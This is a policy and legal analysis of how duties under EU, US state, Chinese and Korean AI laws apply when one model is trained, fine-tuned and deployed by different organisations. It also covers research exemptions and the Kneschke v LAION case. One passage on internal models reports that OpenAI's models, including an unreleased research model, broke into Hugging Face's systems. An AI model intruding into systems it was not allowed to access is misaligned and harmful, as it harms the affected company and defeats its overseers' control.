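If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although neither company has crossed the threshold that applies to it. The AI Office's draft would have placed the modifier in the stricter tier if the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, how much compute the original model had used. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks, because the original developer had no duty to do so.

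Hacker and Holweg welcomed this trigger because it would stop companies from escaping the stricter tier by splitting development among several organisations. The Commission left it out of the final guidelines and gave no explanation there.

The gap is narrow when only one company modifies the model. It exists only if the original training used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because a smaller model would need more than a third extra compute to reach 10^25. The gap widens when several companies modify the model in turn. The larger Apertus model used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and three companies that each added 30% of that amount would bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^25.

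The Commission could place the modified model in the Act's stricter tier, because the presumption of systemic risk depends on a model's cumulative compute, regardless of who contributed it. But the Commission would then need to find a provider to carry the duties, and its own indicative measure would not identify one.

More models may soon be close enough to the threshold for this to matter. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

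### Adding risk to the test

Hacker and Holweg, writing about the draft, object that compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Even a little fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and its safeguards can be disabled with very little compute. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation is not a provider, it has no duty to assess the result. The original developer has no such duty either, because it did not fine-tune the model, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover an ordinary chatbot.

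Under a proposed test called compute and consequence scanning, a modifier above the one-third compute threshold would normally be a provider, as in the Commission's rule. A modifier below it would still have to consider what could go wrong, using methods from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If this revealed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used. It would take on the duties of the stricter tier only if the risk was systemic.

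Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would not usually raise concern under this test, but fine-tuning on heavily biased data would. The test also covers changes that involve no training. A program that lets a model search an ordinary company archive would normally be acceptable, while one that lets it search a nuclear regulator's files might make the program's developer a provider.

The two tests could lead to opposite results for the fine-tuning company. Employment records can reflect past discrimination, which a model trained on them may repeat. Hacker and Holweg would require the company to check for this risk and, if it was serious, to take on a provider's duties, whereas the Commission's rule does not require a check. The Commission could use its broader criterion against someone who increased a model's systemic risk with little compute, but bias in one hiring tool would probably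 not count as systemic risk.

The proposed test is less predictable than the one-third rule, because a company can calculate its compute fairly easily, but competent engineers may disagree about whether a risk is major. Whoever modifies the model also assesses the risk, and may miss it if they are careless. Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter approach, which would treat all fine-tuning as substantial unless thorough testing showed otherwise, but thought it too burdensome for companies with few resources. Their compromise has one clear advantage over the one-third rule, because it gives regulators a documented risk check to examine if harm follows.

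They also say that firms "will – and should –" arrange their roles and contracts to limit their risk of being classed as providers. This is a prediction and a recommendation, not evidence that any firm has divided its work for this purpose. A numerical threshold makes such planning easier because a company can decide in advance to stop at 30%.

Provider status may also affect who pays for harm. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer, but not for defects unrelated to its modification. Hacker and Holweg argue that a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a new manufacturer. They suggest finding the cause of a harmful output by testing both versions of the model, which requires someone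 to have kept a copy of the original. If the original does not produce the output at a statistically significant rate, the modification must have caused it.

### A separate rule for high-risk systems

Compute plays no part in Article 25 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools. A third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

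- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. The new provider must then have the system assessed again. An employer that retrained the job-screening app on a few thousand of its own records could therefore become its provider, even though that much training would be negligible under the one-third rule.

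The original provider has to cooperate with the new one by supplying information, technical access and other help. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general chatbot could put this condition in its terms of use, and would then not have to help a customer that ignored it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, notes that it is unsettled what form the restriction must take and whether the seller must back it up with technical safeguards.

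Anyone who supplies a system, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and help the provider needs to comply. This partly closes a gap in the rules for models, since the fine-tuning company will owe the app company information as a supplier even though it owes no documentation as a model provider.

Article 25 exempts suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If a dataset counts as a component, the non-profit in the invented chain is exempt. Because the university lab supplies a general-purpose model, it has no exemption, even though its licence is equally permissive. It is hard to see how the duty would work for the lab, because the app company may use the lab's model without ever having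 been in contact with it.

None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Downstream companies can already complain to the AI Office about model providers that fail to meet their documentation duties. But the fine-tuning company is not a model provider, so until December 2027 the app company can demand from it only what their contract requires.

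### Hard cases

Schnurr's paper discusses several cases where it is unclear whether Article 25 applies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all members of CERRE, supported or contributed to the project, though Schnurr is solely responsible for the conclusions.

In one case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are more doubtful:

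- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool every year on recent applications, which slightly shifts the results for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights through a menu that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

A later change is less likely to require a new assessment if the vendor anticipated a wide range of changes in the original one. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice because it determines in advance how the work of reassessment is divided. Small changes can also add up, as they can under the one-third rule, and Schnurr suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on their combined effect.

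General-purpose systems are harder to classify because they have no original assessment to compare against. A company that uses a chatbot to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same rule to a human resources department that ran a few candidates through ChatGPT, even if staff checked the results by hand. Schnurr is less certain that it applies when staff rank the candidates themselves and use a chatbot only to summarise CVs or compare qualifications. A strict reading would make many ordinary employers providers.

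The original provider may not find out that someone has modified its system. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about changes, and a company that supplies thousands of customers over the internet can hardly monitor them all. The original provider could therefore have to help with a new assessment of a system it did not know had been changed.

Schnurr's hospital case raises a different difficulty, because nobody makes a substantial modification. The hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alerts on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, a change the system's assessment allowed, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alert system now receives risk scores that differ from those its vendor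 tested it with, so it may miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

Agreements between the vendors, or their duty to monitor their products after sale, might reveal the problem. But neither the recalibration nor the unchanged alert system requires a new conformity assessment. If one vendor had sold all four as a single system, it would have had to consider how the recalibration affected the alerts.

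## Who carries the duty under American, Chinese and Korean law

American state laws on the most powerful models place duties on whoever trained the model, whereas the EU AI Act places them on whoever put it on the market. Chinese and South Korean rules base duties on the service or product that reaches users. A different organisation in the same chain can therefore be responsible in each place.

### Three state laws on frontier models

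California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the three share most of their wording. The other two are based on the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The RAISE Act, as amended by a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, copies SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses a slightly shorter version.

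| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated developer | Whoever trained, or started training, a frontier model and has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold | Same as California | Whoever trains, or starts training, a frontier model with enough compute to pass the threshold |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
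| Later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Revenue test for "large" developers | More than $500 million, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research, if accredited and in the state | No exemption |
| Transfer of the model | No rule | New disclosure statement | New disclosure statement |

Only California's law applies so far. New York's governor signed the RAISE amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but large developers have until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin annual independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

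Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. It must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. For a developer below the revenue limit, this report must cover seven items, including the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. None of them concerns risk or training data. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

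The fines also apply only to large developers, and can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A small developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under these provisions.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A laboratory with $100 million in revenue could have met that spending test, but it meets the current revenue test only if its affiliates bring the total above $500 million.

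### Whose compute counts

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold. A single firm that did all this training would be a frontier developer in all three states.

When the work is divided, the laboratory stays below the threshold. In California and New York, the company probably does too, because the test is how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use", and the company used only a fifth of the threshold. California's attorney general could argue that the statutory total includes the original training run and that courts must construe SB 53 liberally. But it is hard to describe the laboratory's earlier use of compute as the company's.

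Illinois left out the words "the person has used", so its definition could make the company a frontier developer based on the model's total compute. A court might well reject that reading, because a hobbyist who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on a home computer would also be a frontier developer.

Unlike SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which gives both states a way to address deliberate splitting. If the laboratory and the company had agreed in advance to share one training run, either state could try to treat them as a single developer and add up their compute. That argument would be much weaker if the company had only downloaded weights that the laboratory published openly. Neither law defines "acting in concert", but the phrase comes close to separating planned division from the ordinary use of open-weight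 models.

SB 53 pools affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for compute. Two subsidiaries that each used 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model could argue that neither had passed the threshold. The state's best answer would be that their parent "initiated" the training and used both shares of the compute. A company that commissions a model may also have "initiated" its training. Under the EU guidelines, only the customer is the provider of a commissioned model, whereas in California both the customer and the contractor could be frontier developers.

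California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The company in this example would have stayed below that threshold too.

New York also dropped its coverage of distilled models from the final version of its act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Californian and Illinois definitions do not mention distilled models either. All three laws therefore cover a distilled model only if its own training passes the threshold, whether one firm or two trained the original and distilled models.

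### Handing over or selling a model

A gap can also exist above the threshold, because a frontier developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. Supplying the model to someone primarily so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

A laboratory might train a model above the threshold and pass it to another company, which finishes the development and launches a product. The laboratory has arguably not deployed the model. In California and New York, the company is not a frontier developer if its own share of the compute was small. If both points hold, neither has to publish the report that an integrated firm would have to publish at launch. The laboratory's argument depends on the purpose of the handover, however, and a licence that lets the company sell the finished model would weaken it.

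Modification by a separate company has a similar effect. Under California and New York law, an integrated firm must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its own frontier model, but a separate company that makes the same changes with little compute need not.

Under the original RAISE bill, as published by the New York State Senate, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer. The amended act omits this rule. A change of ownership now requires only a new disclosure statement identifying the large developer, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Illinois has the same requirement.

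A buyer that has trained nothing is therefore unlikely to inherit the main duties. The seller remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" a frontier model, but its safety framework needs to cover only its own frontier models, and it no longer owns the one it sold. New York and Illinois can fine "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. Neither law defines "large frontier model", and the fine of $1,000 a day is for failing to file the statement, so it does not penalise poor risk management.

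New York's regulator could fix some of this itself, since the act lets it adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law has not changed any of these definitions. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed displacing state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but Congress has not enacted it. The dispute was still going on at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a privacy group has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025.

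If Congress did act, SB 53 would not apply where the federal law pre-empted it. An existing federal executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models but gives no compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The order leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

### Strong models below the threshold

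A powerful model can fall outside these laws even when one firm does all the work. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a firm could match an existing frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The effect depends on whether a duty applies to the developer or to each model. Under the three state laws, training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but its safety framework and transparency reports need to cover only its frontier models. Such a company might have to publish risk assessments for one very large model but have no duties for a more capable model that it trained more efficiently.

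California's whistleblower rules protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold for frontier models. The corresponding rule in Illinois refers only to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models today exceed 10^26 training operations, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even if those forecasts are right, efficient training could keep other strong models below that threshold. A missing safety report is therefore poor evidence that dividing the work caused a gap in disclosure, unless a single firm developing the same model would have had to publish one.

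### California's training-data law

AB 2013, another Californian law, has no compute or revenue threshold. It requires the developer of a generative AI system to post a summary of its training data before making the system publicly available to Californians, even for free. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a system for use by the public. This includes state and local agencies, so a public university is not exempt merely because it is public.

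Retraining and fine-tuning are substantial modifications if they materially change how a system works or performs. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) confirms that this includes fine-tuning another organisation's model. The fine-tuning company in the invented chain would therefore probably have to describe its billion tokens of employment records, a duty it does not have under the EU's one-third rule.

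The law lists twelve items for the summary, which a 2025 act reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) re-enacted. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the approximate number of data points;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
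- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why;
- when somebody collected the data and when the developer first used them.

The dataset non-profit has no duty under this law because it builds no AI system, but the university lab must name it as a source and describe its 15 trillion tokens. Together, the lab and the fine-tuning company therefore describe everything that an integrated firm would have to.

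That coverage depends on the lab making its model publicly available. If the lab licensed the model privately to the fine-tuning company, it might not owe a summary. The company could argue that it only has to describe its own billion tokens, because the duty concerns data "used by the developer". A regulator could respond that the same section also refers to the datasets used in the system's development, but the narrower wording comes first and defines the duty. The other 15 trillion tokens could then go undescribed.

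### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado regulates automated decisions instead of powerful models. In May 2026 it repealed its 2024 AI Act before its main rules had taken effect and replaced it with SB 26-189. The new law covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

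In the invented chain, the app company is the developer of the screening tool and the employer is its deployer. If the tool contributes to rejecting an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The employer must also tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists these duties, along with a requirement that both developers and deployers keep compliance records for at least three years. Each violation can cost up to $20,000.

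An applicant could learn the app company's name this way without hearing of the university lab, even though the app relies heavily on the lab's model. The employer would have the same duties if it bought the app from an integrated firm, but it would be both developer and deployer if it built the tool itself.

Colorado also limits how the parties can divide responsibility by contract. Liability depends on the tool's intended use, and a clause that indemnifies a party for its own violations is void, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. So the app company could not use its contract to make the employer pay for the app company's breach.

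### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The Measures have no compute threshold, so a laboratory can train a very large model without being covered if it offers no public service, while a small company with a public chatbot is covered.

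The Measures define a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service, including through an API. A provider must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain any necessary consent for personal data and take steps to improve the quality of its training data. It is also responsible for the content its service produces. During an inspection, it must explain the source, scale and types of its training data.

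Dividing the work shifts these duties towards the company that serves the public and narrows some of them. A provider that trains its own model is responsible for how it did the pre-training. A company that builds a public service on another's model must use a model from a lawful source, but it did not choose the original training data and may be unable to explain them to an inspector. The laboratory that trained the model could explain the data, but it is not a provider if it publishes the weights without offering a service.

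The Measures do not define "the public", so it is uncertain whether selling an app to employers counts as offering a service to the public. An integrated firm selling the same app would face the same uncertainty, so dividing development among separate organisations does not cause it.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, allows a lighter local registration for applications that call a model already on file. It also requires applications to display the name of the model they use. Under a similar rule, users of Composer 2 would have known at launch that it was built on Kimi.

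### South Korea's two kinds of operator

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It distinguishes AI developers, which develop AI and provide it to others, from AI-using business operators, which use that AI to offer products or services. Both are "AI business operators" and can carry the same duties. The Act treats a company that only uses a finished product as a user, so an employer that buys the screening app is not an AI business operator.

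The Act treats AI used to make significant judgments about people, including hiring decisions, as high-impact. The operator of a high-impact system must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. It must also be ready to explain the system's results and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The enforcement decree lets an operator that uses AI rely on measures the developer has already taken, unless the operator significantly changes what the system does. If the app company turns a general model into a hiring tool, it probably cannot rely on that rule.

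A separate safety duty applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria on how advanced and risky they are. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to respond to safety incidents. The threshold applies to the system's cumulative compute, regardless of how many organisations supplied it. If a laboratory used 9 × 10^25 operations and a company added 2 × 10^25, the finished system would meet the threshold. However, the Act addresses operators in general and does not clearly assign the duty when several share a system.

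### The invented chain under each law

At 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the university lab's model is far below the threshold in any of the state frontier laws, and an integrated firm would have no duties under them either. To show how dividing development can affect these duties, the table below adds a larger chain in which the lab uses 9 × 10^25 operations and the fine-tuning company adds 2 × 10^25. The comparable integrated firm has more than $500 million in revenue.

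| Law | Integrated firm's duty | Who carries it when the work is divided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois, original chain | None | Nobody | No duty to lose |
| SB 53 and RAISE, enlarged chain | Safety framework, transparency report and incident reports | Probably nobody, unless RAISE treats the two as acting in concert | Lost |
| Illinois, enlarged chain | The same, plus annual audits from 2028 | Possibly the fine-tuning company, with framework and audits only if it is large | Moved in part, or lost on a narrower reading |
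| AB 2013 | Summary of all training data | Lab and fine-tuning company, each for its own data | Narrowed for each, kept across the chain |
| Colorado | Developer's duties for the hiring tool | App company | Kept |
| China, if the app is open to the public | Lawful training, lawful sources and responsibility for content | App company, which did none of the pre-training | Moved and narrowed |
| South Korea, hiring duties | Risk management, explanations, supervision and records | App company | Kept, with less access to the facts |
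| South Korea, enlarged chain | Safety duty for high-compute systems, if the other criteria apply | An operator further down the chain | Moved, though to whom is unclear |

The duties lost in this table come from laws that depend on how much compute a particular developer uses. Duties tied to the finished product are more likely to still apply, because someone still has to sell it. But having a duty does not give the app company the lab's records, and neither Colorado's disclosures to applicants nor Korea's hiring duties would by themselves show how the lab trained its model.

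### One chain in three countries

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes the model's weights, a Californian company fine-tunes them, and a South Korean company sells the screening app only in South Korea. Chinese, American and Korean law each apply to part of the chain, but no authority is responsible for all of it.

The Chinese laboratory has a good argument that the Interim Measures do not apply to its release, because publishing weights is not a generative AI service. If it also runs a public chatbot in China, it may have to explain its training data to Chinese regulators. The Measures do not require it to give that explanation to foreign companies that download the weights.

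The Californian company used too little compute for SB 53 to apply. AB 2013 may not apply either, because being located in California is not enough to create the duty. That law covers systems made publicly available to Californians, and this company supplies its model only to a Korean customer.

The Korean app company still has to meet the hiring rules, including the requirement to give an overview of the training data. It can ask its Californian supplier about the employment records and put that request in a contract. The licence attached to the weights may be the only contract either company has with the Chinese laboratory.

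South Korea's Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so the Californian company, and perhaps the Chinese laboratory, could count as an AI developer under it. Enforcement would be difficult because only foreign operators above certain size thresholds must appoint a representative in the country.

The American frontier laws would become relevant again for a larger Chinese model. Crowell & Moring read them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. A laboratory that used more than 10^26 operations and published its weights worldwide could therefore owe each state a transparency report, even if its only commercial customers were in Asia. The states could seek fines only if the laboratory and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue, and would then have to collect them from a company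 that might have no assets in the United States.

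## Research exemptions in statute and in court

The first two organisations in the hypothetical chain, the dataset non-profit and the university lab, can describe their work as research. EU law exempts some research from duties that would apply to a company. The AI Act excludes certain research models, and copyright law lets research bodies copy works even where the owners have barred others from doing so. A company further down the chain may then sell a product that depends on the exempt work.

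### Three exclusions in the AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models, "including their output", that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads this narrowly, as requiring that research be the only purpose of both building the model and using it. Recital 25 supports that reading because it keeps any other AI system subject to the Act even when scientists use it for research.

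The Act does not define scientific research, but the recital contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its production. By analogy, training a small model with a planted flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific, while work on using chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a new training method can start as science and end up in every model a company sells.

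The exclusion ends when somebody uses the model for another purpose. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023, in a passage Pistillo cites, that a public release will usually end it too, because research is unlikely to be the release's sole purpose. On that view, the university lab lost the exclusion when it published its weights.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, whether or not the work is scientific. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion ends at release, and some of the duties that then apply concern the earlier work. The European Commission gives the example of the duty to document training and testing, which a provider can meet only if it kept records. A company developing a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold,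 or of learning that it will cross it, so the notice may be due before training is complete.

The third exclusion is in Article 3(63), where the definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 adds that these must be the model's only purposes during that time.

| Provision | What it excludes | When the exclusion ends | Records carried into commercial use |
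|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models built and used only for scientific research | When somebody uses the model for anything else, and probably on public release | None that the Act required during the research |
| Article 2(8) | All research, testing and development before release | On release or first use | The provider must document training and testing |
| Article 3(63) | Models in research or prototyping, from the definition of a general-purpose model | On release | Same as for Article 2(8) |

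An integrated firm that plans to sell its model knows from the first day of training that it will need the records, but a university lab training a model for a scientific paper has no reason to expect this. If a company later builds the lab's model into a product, research is no longer the only purpose, so the research exclusions end, as they should, and the Act applies again. But if the lab's release was not commercial, the model still has no provider, so nobody takes on a provider's duties.

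The words "including their output" raise a further problem. Suppose the lab uses its model only for research but publishes a trillion tokens of text that the model generated, and a company trains a commercial model on that text. As the new model's provider, the company has to describe its training data, but nobody has to document the lab's model, even though it generated that data.

### Models used only inside a company

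A developer may also keep a model to itself permanently. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that an unreleased research model had the broadest confirmed role. The incident gave practical importance to an old question about whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to a model that only the developer's staff use.

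The argument that the EU AI Act's duties do not apply to unreleased research models starts from Article 2. It covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet *Internet Law Review*, also draws on the definitions of provider and general-purpose model, and concludes that the documentation, evaluation and incident reporting duties all depend on a model being placed on the market. On this reading, an internal research model that nobody meant to release falls outside the Act, though Zhang accepts that there is real room for interpretation. A European Commission overview page also describes research and prototyping before release as outside the Act.

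Pistillo argues for the opposite reading in three steps. First, developers seldom use a bare model, because it needs tools, permissions and other software to do useful work, and with these it becomes an AI system. Second, a system that a company supplies for its own use in the EU has been "put into service". Third, under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has integrated it into its own system and put that system into service. Pistillo concludes that the internal model is covered unless it falls within the narrow exclusion for scientific research.

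The European Commission largely agrees. It leaves internal use outside the rules only if the use is not essential to serving third parties and does not affect people's rights. Its Q&A on general-purpose models adds a third condition, that the model must not be a systemic-risk model.

The third condition matters most for a leading laboratory, whose best research models are likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP. It is also easy to miss. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* gives "generally, no" as the answer on internal use but lists only the first two conditions.

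For systemic-risk models, the case for coverage seems stronger. Otherwise, as Pistillo notes, the Act could apply to a modest internal system built on a specialised model but not to a company's most capable models. But the argument relies heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The word "before" in Article 3(63) is also a problem for both sides, because if a company never intends to market a model, the period before marketing could be read as lasting forever or as never having begun.

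Geography is a more serious weakness. If only staff in California use the model, it is hard to say that the company has put anything into service in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply where European colleagues use the system's output, such as research results, but that provision concerns systems and nobody has tested it for this purpose. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the OpenAI incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used its new enforcement powers that August to ask leading developers about security, safety and copyright. The developers' answers would not settle the law.

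Dividing the work could change whether a model below the systemic-risk tier is covered. If a chatbot company uses an internal model to write most of the chatbot's training data, the internal model is arguably covered because it is essential to a service. If an independent institute runs the same model and gives the data away, the institute provides no commercial service and the chatbot company has no internal model. California's SB 53 avoids this problem for the largest developers. It applies to them because they trained the model, whatever they meant to do with it, and it expressly requires them to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

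### Text and data mining in EU copyright law

Training data usually consist of other people's works, and collecting them means copying them. EU copyright law permits some of this copying through two exceptions in Directive 2019/790. Both cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. They may keep the copies to verify their results. Rightholders cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid this mining are unenforceable. Article 4 covers mining by anyone, including companies, for any purpose, but only if the rightholder has not reserved the right to mine the work. For material publicly available online,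 an appropriate reservation is machine-readable, such as an instruction in a website's code that crawlers can detect.

A research organisation must have research as its primary goal and either work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. To prevent companies from using a research body as a front, an organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and enjoys preferential access to its results.

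An institute is excluded only if both parts of that test are met. If a company controls the institute's board and receives its datasets a month before anyone else, the institute cannot use Article 3. If the institute instead publishes the datasets to everyone at the same time, the company has no preferential access, and the institute can qualify however much influence the company has. The safeguard therefore works well against private arrangements but poorly against open publication, which is how datasets and open-weight models normally pass from one organisation to another.

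In the invented chain, suppose that a tenth of the non-profit's 15 trillion tokens come from websites with valid opt-outs. An integrated firm would have to rely on Article 4 and leave out 1.5 trillion tokens. The university lab may use all 15 trillion if it trains for scientific research. The fine-tuning company then downloads weights trained on all 15 trillion. It has ignored nobody's opt-out, because it has not mined the websites itself, but it benefits from text that it could not have used directly.

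Article 3 permits a research body to copy works, but not to publish the copies for anyone to download. A non-profit that publishes whole web pages needs another legal basis. If it publishes links instead, each company that follows them makes its own copies and needs its own exception.

### Kneschke v LAION

LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, published a dataset of links to images paired with descriptions. To build it, LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website and used software to compare the picture with its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary language, prohibited automated programs, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Kneschke sued over the download. The case concerned how the dataset was made, not the training of a model or anything a model produced,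 as IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) explains.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It applied Germany's version of Article 3 and accepted that building a dataset can be scientific research because researchers can use it to make new findings, even though the dataset itself contains none. The court found that LAION's purpose was not commercial because it gave the dataset away, and considered it irrelevant that companies might also use the dataset to train their products. Kneschke had pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, but had not shown that the company had both decisive influence and preferential access.

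The court also suggested, without deciding the point, that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable, since modern software can understand it.

On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal, according to *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* (Hogan Lovells) reports that the court found LAION could rely on the research exception as a non-commercial association that conducts AI research. The court also found that the general exception applied, because the agency's reservation was not machine-readable, according to the law firm Freshfields. The court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice.

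The second ground weakens the case as evidence of a gap. If the reservation was ineffective, a company could have made the same copy for its own product under the general exception, so LAION's research status made no difference to whether Kneschke's photograph could be copied. That status would matter for a photograph with a valid machine-readable opt-out, which LAION could still download but a company could not.

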